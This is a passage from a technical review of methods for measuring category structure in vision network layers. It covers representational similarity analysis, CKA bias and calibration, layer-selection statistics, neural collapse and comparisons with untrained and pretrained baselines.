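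### Testing many layers and reporting the best

If a researcher tests 20 layers separately at the 0.05 level and none of them has any relation to the labels, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%, assuming the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers usually have similar matrices, which lowers this chance but not to 5%. The highest score is also too high on average, because a layer is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its score.

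Studies commonly report the score of the best-matching layer. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compares networks with six human brain regions at eight points in training, and at each point it reports the score of the layer that best matches each region. The best layer can change between points, so some of the differences between the scores may come from selecting the layer this way.

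The permutation test can account for choosing the best-scoring layer. For each shuffle, the researcher scores every layer against the same shuffled labels and keeps only the highest score. The result is significant if the highest score with the true labels is unusually high compared with these maxima. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between them, so the test is less strict than one that treats 20 similar layers as 20 independent attempts. A significant result shows that at least one layer matches the labels. Testing whether layer 12 matches them better than layer 11 requires a bootstrap of the difference. Instead of accounting for the selection in the permutation test, the researcher can choose the layer with one set of images and report its score on a different set.

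### Calibrating scores against shuffled images

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues applied this reasoning to comparisons between networks. They were testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world more similarly as they become larger and more capable. Larger networks tend to have more layers and more units per layer, and both can raise a similarity score even when the networks have nothing in common.

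They shuffle the images for one of the two networks, so that its response to a dog might be paired with the other network's response to a truck. They repeat this at least 200 times and set a threshold τ near the 95th percentile of the resulting scores. For a measure with a maximum of 1, an original score *s* above the threshold becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), and a score below it becomes 0. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

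One study tested the effect of layer selection on pairs of artificial networks with random activations. The highest CKA score over all pairs of layers was greater for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Calibrating the maximum score removed this increase, but calibrating each pair of layers separately did not.

They then compared vision and language networks in 204 combinations, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The table shows how strongly three similarity scores rose with the ability of the language model, as a correlation across the combinations:

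| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity, after rotating one set of points onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, among each item's 10 nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 combinations were still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Much of the apparent growth in overall similarity disappeared, but the growth in shared neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

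RSA did not have the problem with layer width that affected other measures. With unrelated random data, its scores stayed near zero regardless of the number of units, because correlation subtracts the average from each list of distances. Selecting the best-scoring layer can still inflate an RSA score.

Layer width can greatly inflate CKA scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the score of two sets of unrelated random activations. With *n* images and *P* units in each layer, it simplifies to *P*/(*P* + *n* + 1). Two unrelated layers of 4,096 units would score about 0.98 with 100 images and 0.29 with 10,000. The effect is usually smaller in real layers because their units are correlated.

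The inflation comes from the diagonal of the similarity matrix, where each image is compared with itself. These values grow with the number of units and are large in any layer, so they raise the CKA between any two wide layers. Debiased CKA removes their contribution. When Murphy and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with human brain recordings, ordinary CKA was nearly as high after they shuffled the recordings as before. Debiased CKA was about zero after shuffling. Before shuffling, it was slightly positive for brain scans and about zero for magnetic recordings taken from outside the head.

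A label permutation test remains valid with ordinary CKA, because the shuffled scores have the same upward bias as the true one. The bias matters when a researcher interprets the size of a score or compares layers of different widths.

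## How category structure changes across layers and during training

A depth profile plots each layer's label match against the layer's position in the network, with another line for each control RDM. It can show roughly where a network stops grouping images by appearance and starts grouping them by category. Plotting the same measures against training time shows when the grouping by category develops.

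### Reading a depth profile

The correlation between a layer's distance matrix and the category labels can rise because the network separates the categories more, or because it discards other information. Suppose a large image set combines two categories with two backgrounds in equal numbers, and the squared distance between two images is the sum of a category part and a background part. In an early layer, a difference in category adds 2 and a difference in background adds 8. In a later layer, the category still adds 2 but the background adds only 1. The Pearson correlation with the category labels rises from 0.24 to 0.89 solely because the background part shrinks, which also lowers the correlation with the background labels from 0.97 to 0.45.

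Categories may also continue to move apart in later layers after a rank correlation plateaus, because the correlation reaches its maximum once every different-category distance is larger than every same-category distance. The ratio of within-category to between-category distances would show this further separation.

If the match with a label RDM falls in the last layers, those layers may be separating different categories from the ones in the label RDM. ImageNet, for example, treats toy poodles and miniature poodles as separate categories. If the last layers of an ImageNet network spread the breeds out, the match with a "dog" label could fall while the network became better at telling the breeds apart, as its task requires.

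Coloured matrices are a poor substitute for the plot when comparing distances across layers. In the VGG-19 matrices from the texture study by de Paolis and colleagues, each layer has its own colour scale, so equally bright cells in two layers can represent different distances.

### Which layers to compare

Layers that distinguish the same things can still differ in label match because their operations differ. AlexNet has five convolutional layers but pools only after the first, second and fifth. Pooling makes an object's exact position matter less, which can raise the label match, so a profile should not mix pooled and unpooled outputs. It also should not mix values from before and after the ReLU, which can change the label match too. The simplest rule is to record the output of the same operation in every block.

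A jump in the label match between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer may come from the loss of position. A flattened convolutional layer keeps a separate number for every position, whereas a fully connected layer has no positions. If a second profile that uses the average of each feature map has no such jump, the loss of position is the likely explanation.

Layers also differ in size, which has little effect on an ordinary RSA correlation but matters for CKA and for any method that fits weights to a layer. Researchers can compare different architectures by choosing layers at similar fractions of total depth, as De Paolis and colleagues did with five layers from each of their 12 networks.

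### From visual features to categories

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* measures how each of AlexNet's 8 layers and VGG-16's 16 layers responds to 92 photographs of isolated objects, and compares the responses with a matrix of human similarity judgements. Sixteen people made the judgements by arranging the photographs so that similar objects lay close together, and all but one reported sorting them by category. In both networks, the last layer matched the judgements better than any earlier layer.

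Other people also described the photographs for the study. Their descriptions produced a feature model, based on 120 properties such as "eye" and "red", and the category model described earlier, with its 114 matrices. The convolutional layers resembled the feature model more closely, while the fully connected layers were closer to the category model. Among the convolutional layers, the late ones correlated most strongly with object parts, which suggests a stage between simple visual features and whole categories.

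The study reweighted each layer to predict the human judgements as well as possible before computing these profiles, so the profiles do not show the layers' raw distances. It tested the weights on photographs left out of the fitting. Convolutional layers received one weight per feature map and fully connected layers one per unit, so the fitting had far more freedom in the fully connected layers. The study fitted the feature and category models the same way. Some of the late layers' resemblance to the category model may therefore come from fitting both to the same judgements.

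Even with this help, no layer matched the judgements as well as the category model did, and adding the fully connected layers to the category model did not improve it. VGG-16 made fewer classification errors than AlexNet (29.5% against 42.6%) but did not match the judgements better. The category structure of a deeper and more accurate network may therefore be no closer to that of humans.

In *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021) used a graded label matrix for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They computed it from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general concepts to specific ones. The similarity of two categories is 2*N*/(*N*₁ + *N*₂), where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are their depths in the tree and *N* is the depth of the most specific concept that includes both. Categories at depths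 10 and 8 whose most specific shared concept is at depth 6 have a similarity of 12/18 = 0.67.

In one study, researchers passed 50,000 validation images through a pretrained AlexNet, averaged the activation patterns within each category, and correlated the similarities between categories with those in WordNet. They took all activations from before the ReLU.

| AlexNet layer | Correlation with WordNet |
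|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 0.21 |
| Convolutional 2 | 0.15 |
| Convolutional 3 | 0.41 |
| Convolutional 4 | 0.51 |
| Convolutional 5 | 0.53 |
| Last fully connected | 0.56 |

Most of the rise came between the second and third layers. The broad division between living things and artefacts was visible in early layers, while finer groups became prominent only in later ones. The last layer matched WordNet better for living things (0.70) than for artefacts (0.41). This may be because living things that are close in WordNet look more alike, and Huang and colleagues attribute the structure to shared visual features.

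They tested one rival explanation, that related objects often appear in the same photograph. They trained another AlexNet on images with everything outside the box around a single object painted white, though the box still included a little background. Its category similarities correlated at 0.83 with those of the original network, so the structure does not depend on other objects in the scene.

The 5,640 texture photographs also grouped more strongly by class in deeper layers, although the networks had never learned the 47 texture classes. For each layer, de Paolis and colleagues multiplied every pair of feature maps position by position and summed the products. The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records which features occur together but not where. They used the distances between these matrices in the clustering described earlier, which measures how much information a layer gives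 about the human labels.

The information that an image's cluster gave about its class increased with depth in most of the 12 networks and was usually highest in the last of the five layers. It never exceeded about 2.7 bits, compared with the 5.5 bits needed to identify a class. Even at that maximum, knowing an image's cluster would leave the equivalent of about seven equally likely classes.

De Paolis and colleagues then compared each network's best layer with its Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. The correlation with the average score was −0.13, which was not significant. They conclude that a good model of object recognition need not group textures as people do. With only 12 networks, however, a correlation had to exceed about 0.58 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed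 a moderate relationship.

### Structure that disappears in late layers

A profile can also peak in the middle of a network. Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020), in *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, showed an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 the same 42 objects as photographs, detailed line drawings and highly simplified sketches. They made an RDM for each kind of picture and compared the three within each layer. To keep the layers comparable, they used only the pooling and fully connected layers.

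The photograph and drawing matrices were very similar in the middle layers, but their similarity dropped sharply after the fourth of the five pooling layers. The photograph and sketch matrices showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The drawing and sketch matrices grew steadily more similar up to the layer before the output. The network classified the photographs well and the drawings poorly, although people recognised both almost perfectly.

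Singer and colleagues tested whether the late layers relied too heavily on texture, which line drawings mostly lack. They repeated the analysis with a VGG-16 trained on a version of ImageNet that weakens this reliance. The similarity between photographs and drawings largely returned in the late layers, and the network classified drawings better. They also froze the original network up to the fourth pooling layer and fine-tuned the rest on about 50 drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. This made its accuracy on drawings about as high as on photographs.

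The frozen layers must therefore have contained enough information to recognise the drawings, even though the original late layers used it poorly. Neither change solved the problem for sketches. The middle-layer match does not prove category structure, since a photograph and a line drawing of the same object share an outline. To find out whether the network groups each kind of picture by category, a researcher would need to score the RDM for each kind against the labels separately.

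### Simple features in late layers

Some evidence fits the view that a network's layers progress from representing edges and colours to representing shapes and then categories. In *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, Guest and Love (2019) showed Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, 50 sets of three photographs. In each set, one object shared the test object's shape and another shared its colour. In early layers, the test object's activation pattern was closer to that of the colour match. This reversed at layer 13, and the pattern stayed closer to that of the shape match in later layers.

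Later layers still represented simple features. Guest and Love also used 81 small striped patches that varied in the angle and spacing of their stripes. Both properties were among the main directions of variation in every layer. They then placed one patch on the left of the image and compared it with all 81 patches on the right. In later layers, a patch tended to match its exact copy on the other side more closely. They conclude that later layers represent angle and spacing more precisely too.

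But the test with separated patches also measures tolerance to position, because moving a patch changes its flattened pattern in an early layer. The improvement with depth may show only that later layers recognise the same stripes in more places, not that they measure them more finely.

In another experiment, they taught a simple classifier two categories from one example each, such as a big blue square and a small red circle, and tested it on other combinations of size, colour and shape. Accuracy rose with depth when the shapes were in different places, but when they were all in the centre, it fell at first and rose again in later layers. Overlapping pixels probably raised accuracy in the early layers, so a high label match at the start of a profile may depend on how the objects are placed.

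A control match does not necessarily weaken as the label match rises. In Zeman and colleagues' study of shape and category, the shape match for Set A was higher in the final layer than in the first in all four networks. Researchers should therefore compute every control at every layer, even for a property as simple as edge angle.

### Category structure during training

A profile over training uses copies of the network saved at different times. Huang and colleagues trained an AlexNet from scratch for 50 epochs, each one pass through about 1.2 million images. After every epoch, they compared its category similarities with WordNet and measured its accuracy on the validation images.

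The network had arranged the categories long before it could reliably tell them apart. The correlation with WordNet reached 0.60 within the first epoch, when the network classified only 8.9% of the images correctly (chance is 0.1%). It took at least 40 epochs to approach its final accuracy of 51%.

Sorting the categories into 19 broad groups, such as birds and devices, helps show which part of the arrangement came first. Between groups, the correlation with WordNet similarities levelled off at 0.65 within the first epoch. Within groups, where a crane might be closer to a flamingo than to other birds, the average correlation took about 40 epochs to level off at 0.38. The difference in timing is better evidence for coarse-to-fine learning than the difference between 0.65 and 0.38, because group averages are less noisy and WordNet similarities vary less within a group, which tends to lower the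 correlation there.

These curves use category averages, so the match with a same/different matrix for individual images could change differently. Plotting that match alongside the WordNet match and the accuracy would show whether it does.

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of AlexNet to sort 866 of the categories into either 2 or 19 broad classes, and compared them with a version trained on all 1,000 categories. Through the first four layers, the similarity matrices correlated at more than 0.89 with those of the 1,000-category network. Each version had an extra output layer after AlexNet's original last layer. In that original last layer, the correlation was still 0.89 for the 19-class network but only 0.65 for the 2-class network, whose finer groups had almost vanished. The training labels mainly affected the later layers, so early-layer similarities that match the labels are weak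 evidence that the network learned those particular categories.

### Neural collapse

Long training can remove the relations between categories from the last layer before the classifier. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three families of convolutional networks on seven image collections with equally many images per category. They continued for 300 or 350 epochs, long after the networks had begun to classify almost every training image correctly. Each category's training images converged, as described earlier, and the category averages moved towards equal spacing. The classifier's decision also became equivalent to choosing the category with the nearest average.

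The final angle between the averages follows from a short calculation. Let there be *K* categories, and subtract the overall average from each category average. The resulting vectors *m*₁ to *m*ₖ add up to zero. Suppose they all have length *r* and every two of them have the same cosine *c*. The squared length of their sum is then

*Kr*² + *K*(*K* − 1)*r*²*c* = 0,

which gives *c* = −1/(*K* − 1). No arrangement of *K* equally long vectors can make all the angles wider. With two categories, the averages point in opposite directions. With four, they form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

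For *K* = 10, the cosine is −1/9, or about −0.11, which is an angle of 96.4 degrees. The distance between any two category averages is *r*√(20/9), or about 1.49*r*, so the cat average is exactly as far from the dog average as from the truck average.

With ten training images from each of ten categories, a fully collapsed layer would have 450 same-category distances of zero and 4,500 equal different-category distances. Its RDM would be a scaled copy of the same/different matrix, so the Pearson correlation between the two would be 1. The RDM would separate the ten categories perfectly but contain no information about which of them are alike.

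Comparing a collapsed layer with a hierarchical label matrix could hide the loss of relations between categories. If the matrix divides the CIFAR-10 categories into four vehicles and six animals, and assigns 0.5 to pairs from different categories in the same group, the layer's distances would still correlate with it at 0.68. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between same-category and different-category pairs. A test for relations between categories should therefore leave out the same-category pairs. The remaining 4,500 distances in a collapsed layer would be identical, so no correlation could be calculated.

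Real networks usually do not fully reach this state. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest layers typically have less variation within categories than intermediate layers do, but do not collapse exactly. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) points out that the definition also applies only to training images. Test images stay more spread out within their categories. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues could find their strongest match with WordNet in AlexNet's last layer, since their images were new to the network, which misclassified about half of them.

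*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and Stengel, 2023) reports some degree of collapse in most intermediate layers, usually more in deeper ones. Almost all the reduction in within-category variation took place in the shallower layers, while the angles between category averages kept growing with depth. A rising label match can therefore have different causes at different depths, and plotting the average within-category and between-category distances separately helps to distinguish them. Researchers should first divide both distances by the layer's overall average distance, because activations have different scales in different layers.

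The depth at which categories separate also depends on the task. Parker and colleagues found that networks needed only their shallower layers to learn simple image collections but all their layers to learn difficult ones. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar effect when some training labels are wrong. The more labels the experimenters corrupted, the deeper the layer at which they could classify images by the nearest category average. A finding that categories emerge in layer 8 therefore applies to the network and labels tested.

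An intermediate layer can be far from collapse, as in the CIFAR-10 network in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The similarities given earlier (0.86 among vehicles, 0.85 among animals and 0.72 between the two) come from its third and last convolutional layer, which is followed by two fully connected layers. These values are high partly because the analysis used post-ReLU activations, which are never negative, and did not subtract the overall average. If the ten category vectors were equally long and every pair's similarity matched its block's average, the subtraction would change the figures to about 0.37 among vehicles, 0.16 among animals and −0.40 between the two. Full collapse would make all three −0.11, so the vehicle and animal blocks would disappear.

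## Comparing the network with untrained and off-the-shelf pretrained ones

A depth profile shows where category structure appears in a network, but not what caused it. A network trained to tell dogs from trucks may group images by category because of that training, because of earlier training on other photographs, or because the dogs in the image set look alike. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher repeats the analysis with the same images on networks with different training histories.

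### What each baseline isolates

Even an untrained network tends to give similar activation patterns to images with similar pixels. If most of the dogs are brown and most of the trucks are red, the untrained network will probably have a label match above zero. That score estimates how much label match the architecture and the images produce without training.

An off-the-shelf pretrained network shows what general visual training adds, but that training may have included the categories being studied. ImageNet, for example, has many dog breeds and several kinds of truck, so a network trained on it has already learned from thousands of labelled dogs and trucks. Such a network is a more neutral baseline for categories that ImageNet does not cover.

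A fine-tuned network starts from the off-the-shelf weights, so the difference between the two shows what fine-tuning added. Suppose the label match is 0.15 in an untrained network, 0.40 in an off-the-shelf one and 0.55 after fine-tuning. General training raised the score by 0.25, and fine-tuning raised it by another 0.15. The smaller gain from fine-tuning does not mean that the task matters less than general training, because the same architecture trained only on the task might reach 0.50. Both kinds of training can teach the same features, and the gain from those shared features is counted toward whichever training came first.

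For a network trained from scratch, the exact baseline is its own starting weights, which the researcher should save before training. An off-the-shelf network was trained on different images and different labels, so the researcher cannot tell from this comparison whether the images or the labels caused a difference. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researcher can train another copy on the same images with different labels, much as Huang and colleagues trained versions of AlexNet on 2, 19 or 1,000 classes.

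### Making the comparison fair

The networks should have the same architecture where possible. They should all receive the same images, with each network's own preprocessing, and none should have trained on those images. The researcher should compare the same layers in each network, preferably all of them, because training can change which layer matches best. Each condition also needs several runs with different seeds.

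If the researcher froze the first ten layers during fine-tuning, the distance matrices for those layers should be identical before and after. A difference suggests a mistake, such as different preprocessing, or an effect of batch normalisation, whose stored averages can change during training even when the weights do not.

Researchers make untrained networks in different ways. Some give the network new starting weights, which keep nothing from training. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, instead replaced each layer's trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, so their copies kept the overall scale of the trained weights in each layer.

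Batch normalisation complicates the untrained baseline too, because an untrained network has only the software's default values in place of averages from training. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, tested one untrained network with these defaults and another that first processed 50 batches of images to set the averages without changing its weights. Researchers should report which version they used.

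Choices such as image size and distance measure can determine whether an untrained network seems better than a trained one. In Leutenegger's earlier comparison, the untrained network matched human early visual cortex better than the trained one when the images were 224 pixels wide, but not at 32 pixels, the size used in training. The new study traces this advantage to the combination of correlation distance and average responses. Unless the researcher subtracts each unit's average over all the images, the profile of averages, which all the images share, can dominate the distances. The same is true of locations in the brain.

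Leutenegger tested this explanation on brain scans of eight other people. With the shared profile left in the brain responses, the untrained network was ahead for every person, by 0.116 on average. Removing the differences in overall response strength from both matrices changed the gap to −0.009. With the dataset's standard normalisation, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. A simple model of brightness and contrast predicted the brain responses better than any of the networks when Leutenegger fitted each to the data.

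These results concern brain data, but average activations can distort a network's match with the labels in the same way. When comparing trained and untrained networks, it therefore helps to calculate the scores both with and without subtracting each unit's average. The control RDMs should include ones based on brightness and contrast.

### Comparing networks with the labels or with each other

Scoring each network's matrix against the labels shows how well that network groups the chosen categories, while comparing the networks' matrices directly shows whether they arrange the images in the same way. Two networks could agree closely because both group the images by colour, even if neither groups them by category.

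Similar label matches do not imply similar matrices either. If two layers have Pearson correlations *p* and *q* with the label RDM, the correlation between the layers can lie anywhere in the range

*pq* ± √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²)).

If two layers' distance matrices each correlate with the label matrix at 0.5, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If both correlate with the label matrix at 0.9, the correlation between the layers can still be as low as 0.62.

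*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes an extreme case in which two networks compute the same function but their matrices are negatively correlated. The function is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A small example shows how this can happen. Each network below has two hidden units, and the last two columns give their activations:

| Inputs | XOR | Network A | Network B |
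|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Network A computes the answer by subtracting its second unit from its first, and network B by adding its two units. In A, the squared distance is 2 between the two inputs whose answer is 0, and 0 between the two whose answer is 1. In B, these two distances are swapped. The other four distances are 1 in both networks. Although both networks always give the right answer, their distance matrices therefore have a correlation of −1 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0 with the label RDM.

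*What shapes feature representations?* found that similarity between the vision networks it tested depended mainly on whether they had trained on the same task. Untrained networks still had some similarity to trained ones. Similarity also varied by task, and two networks trained to recognise textures were much less alike than two trained to recognise shapes. Researchers should therefore check how much two fine-tuned copies differ from each other before concluding that fine-tuning changed a matrix substantially. It also helps to first remove the effect of pixel similarity, which Cui and colleagues showed can make even random networks look alike.

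Klabunde and colleagues point out that a difference in behaviour is more informative than a difference in matrices. If two networks give clearly different answers, and their final classifiers don't explain the difference, their representations must differ in at least one layer. Networks with different matrices can still give the same answers, as the XOR networks do.

### What the possible results mean

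The table below lists four possible results when a researcher compares a task-trained network and an off-the-shelf pretrained one with the labels.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task-trained network matches | Training on the task created or strengthened the grouping | Whether the network learned the category itself or something that accompanied it in the training images |
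| Both networks match | The grouping does not require training on this task | Whether it comes from general training or from the images alone |
| Neither matches, but the task-trained network is accurate | Category differences make up a small part of the distances in the tested layers | Where and how the network separates the categories |
| The pretrained network matches better | Training on the task weakened this grouping relative to other differences | Whether any information about the category was lost |

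If the studied network and the pretrained one have similar scores, the untrained network is the next one to check. An equally high score there suggests that images within a category look alike. If the untrained network scores lower, general visual training is the better explanation, although the pretrained network may have been trained on labels that include the same categories.

If the pretrained network matches the label RDM better than the trained network does, the training task may divide the images differently from the label RDM. For example, the trained network may have learned to separate dog breeds that the label RDM groups together.

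A pretrained network's features can be useful for the task even if its label match is low. Suppose a layer has 100 units whose activations are either 0 or 1, and a large image set contains equal numbers of dogs and trucks. One unit is 1 for every dog and 0 for every truck, while each of the other 99 is 1 for a random half of the images. Each unit adds either 0 or 1 to the squared distance between two images, so the dog unit accounts for a hundredth of the variance in the squared distances. The label match is √0.01 = 0.10, but a linear probe could classify every image correctly from that one unit.

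If fine-tuning tripled the dog unit's activation, the unit would add 0 or 9 to each squared distance. The label match would rise to 9/√(9² + 99) = 0.67, although the layer would contain no new information. A higher match after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the network learned new features or that existing ones became stronger. A probe on the pretrained layer helps distinguish the two.

### Category clusters with and without labelled training

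In their 2014 comparison of models with the brain, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte measured category structure with a "categoricality index". This is the share of the variance in an RDM explained by a fitted set of category divisions, including animate versus inanimate, faces and bodies. The index was 0.4 for human inferior temporal cortex.

They compared this with 28 models that had little or no labelled training. Sixteen were untrained, nine were trained without labels, two were trained on only 884 labelled images, and the last combined the other 27. After the researchers added noise to make the models comparable with the brain scans, all 28 had an index below 0.16, and most were below 0.1.

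The best layer of the deep network trained on labelled photographs matched the human brain region better than the combined model did, with a tau-a of 0.24 compared with 0.17. A linear classifier distinguished animate from inanimate objects with 96% accuracy using that layer, but only 76% using the combined model.

This does not show that the labels made the difference, because the deep network also had a different architecture and far more training images than the other models. Networks trained on large image collections without labels now allow a closer comparison. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) examined 35 vision networks trained on ImageNet, nine of them without labels. RSA reliably separated these nine from networks of the same broad architecture trained with labels. The training method therefore affects the matrix even when the images are the same, but the study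 did not test whether labels produce stronger category clusters.

The 2014 study also shows why an untrained baseline is necessary. Several models, including an untrained convolutional network, grouped the human faces significantly, because the faces were all frontal and about the same size and so looked alike. The brain region grouped human faces with animal faces, but the models without strong supervision did not, since those faces differed much more in shape and colour.

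Labelled training did not strengthen every category division equally. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found that the deep network's best layer separated human from animal faces, and artificial from natural objects, more strongly than the brain region did, but separated animate from inanimate objects less strongly. A researcher who scored only the animate/inanimate division would have missed much of the category structure in that layer.

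### The same architecture before and after training

Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared trained and untrained versions of the same architectures. They used 64 abstract shapes, some regular and some irregular, and recordings from 119 neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex. The trained networks, including AlexNet and VGG-19, had learned to classify ImageNet photographs but had not been trained on these shapes.

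The highest correlation between a trained layer's matrix and the neurons' matrix was about 0.60, compared with about 0.40 for untrained AlexNet. Training improved the match mostly in the deep convolutional layers, while the early layers of trained and untrained networks matched the neurons about equally well.

In the untrained networks, the matrices changed little from layer to layer and resembled the pixel distances. Units in deeper layers respond to larger parts of the image even without training, so this alone cannot explain the improvement with depth.

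In the last two layers, trained networks scored significantly higher than untrained ones, but Kalfas and colleagues note that this may reflect a sharp drop in the untrained scores. In the VGG networks, the trained scores were also falling by that point. Plotting only the difference between trained and untrained scores could make these layers look like a high point of learning, so the researcher should plot both.

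Storrs and colleagues found a smaller effect of training on raw distances. They compared nine architectures, before and after ImageNet training, with brain scans of 24 people viewing 62 images. Only five had a layer whose match with human inferior temporal cortex improved significantly with training, even without correction for the number of tests. In the trained networks, the match usually peaked about half to three-quarters of the way through, and in most it fell sharply near the output.

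They then combined each network's layers, giving more weight to those that helped predict the brain data. In a further version, they also reweighted the main directions of variation within each layer. They tested all the weights on new people and new images. The table shows how much of the explainable variance (the variance not due to noise) the networks accounted for on average:

| | Weights for whole layers only | Weights within layers too |
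|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | About 20% | 48% |

Training alone added about eight percentage points, but it added 27 when the researchers could adjust the features within layers. The trained networks had therefore learned many useful features, but in the wrong proportions to match the brain. Similarly, training may improve the raw label match only modestly while greatly improving the information a classifier could use.

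An architecture's untrained score can also be a poor guide to its score after training. MobileNet, a small network, had the lowest match of the nine architectures when untrained and the highest after training and reweighting. But Storrs and colleagues had only one trained copy of each architecture, so they could not tell how much of the variation between architectures came from the random seed.

### Off-the-shelf features and kinds of rock

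Sanders and Nosofsky (2020), in *Training Deep Networks to Construct a Psychological Feature Space*, tested whether off-the-shelf features could explain how people classify rocks. They had used people's similarity judgements to place 360 photographs of 30 rock types, such as granite and obsidian, in a space with eight dimensions, including lightness, grain size and shininess. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its output layer, and trained ten copies to predict a rock's position in this space from its photograph. They then averaged the ten copies' predictions.

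For the main test, 125 people learned to sort rocks into ten types, using 120 new photographs divided among three groups of participants. The researchers predicted these people's answers from the distances between rocks. In their model, the similarity of two rocks at distance *d* is *e*^(−*cd*), where *c* is the only adjustable number. The probability that someone assigns a rock to a category is its total similarity to the training examples of that category, divided by its total similarity to all the training examples. The table shows how much of the variance in people's answers the model explained with different features:

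| Features used to calculate the distances | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf ResNet-50 | 78.1% |
| Off-the-shelf, reweighted using judgements of the 360 rocks | 79.7% |
| Off-the-shelf, reweighted using judgements of the 120 test rocks | 86.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained to predict the eight dimensions | 88.2% |
| Eight dimensions from people's own judgements | 89.7% |

The off-the-shelf features were less accurate, but reweighting them with judgements of the test rocks closed most of the gap in explained variance. The trained networks still fitted the answers clearly better by a stricter statistical measure, without using any judgements of those rocks. In the first reweighting, only 375 of the 2,048 off-the-shelf features received any weight, so most did not help predict which rocks people find similar.

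The networks in this experiment learned from similarity judgements instead of category labels, so the experiment does not show what training on rock categories would add. Sanders and Nosofsky acknowledge that training directly on the categories might also produce useful features. The experiment also compared an average of ten trained networks with a single off-the-shelf one, and averaging usually improves predictions by itself.

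### The same architecture with different training images

Training the same architecture on different images can change the network's category structure. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, studied animals and the scenes where they usually appear, such as polar bears and ice. They used a same/different matrix for the kinds of animal and scene, and a co-occurrence matrix that predicted small distances between each animal and its usual scene.

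They trained AlexNet on images in which the link between objects and backgrounds ranged from 0% to 100%. At 0%, objects of the same category were no more likely to share a type of background than objects of different categories. At 100%, they always shared one. The researchers trained five networks at each level and scored the second-to-last layer:

| Link between object and background | Co-occurrence match | Same/different match |
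|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 58% | 0.20 | Below 0.06 |
| 83% | 0.27 | Below 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.32 | Below 0.06 |

The networks at 100% were the most accurate on validation images, at 85%, compared with less than 72% at the other levels. But their same/different match was much lower than that of the networks at 0%, which were trained with unrelated backgrounds. A researcher who tested only the networks at 100% might have concluded that training on categories hardly affects the matrix. The networks at 0% show that training can affect it when the background doesn't help identify the object.

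An off-the-shelf network reflects the images and task it was trained on. In four networks trained on ImageNet, Bracci and colleagues found that the co-occurrence match was highest in the final layers. They also compared two copies of GoogLeNet, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes. The early layers of both matched simple visual features best. In some later layers, the object network arranged the animals by how animate they are. Scene-selective brain regions arranged scenes by how easily someone could move through them, but the scene network did not. A second pretrained network can therefore show whether a result depends on the choice of training images or task.

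### Which measures can tell networks apart

When researchers compare networks' matrices directly, the result also depends on how well the similarity measure detects differences in training. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested this with 19 vision models and 20 image collections in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They used d′, the average similarity within groups of networks minus the average similarity between groups, divided by the typical spread of the two sets of scores. A d′ above 2 usually counts as strong separation.

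Procrustes similarity separated trained from untrained networks with an average d′ of 3.73. Linear predictivity, which predicts one network's activations from weighted sums of another's, reached 0.55. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which computes the weighted sums of each network's activations that correlate most strongly with each other, reached 0.57.

Linear predictivity and CCA are so flexible that they can find a good match between very different networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain that a measure that ignores every reversible linear transformation cannot give meaningful scores when a layer has more dimensions than there are images. With 100 images and 2,048 units, for example, weighted sums of the activations can usually reproduce any list of 100 numbers, including the activations of a random unit.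 Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA partly to avoid this problem, and it reliably matched corresponding layers across networks with different starting weights.

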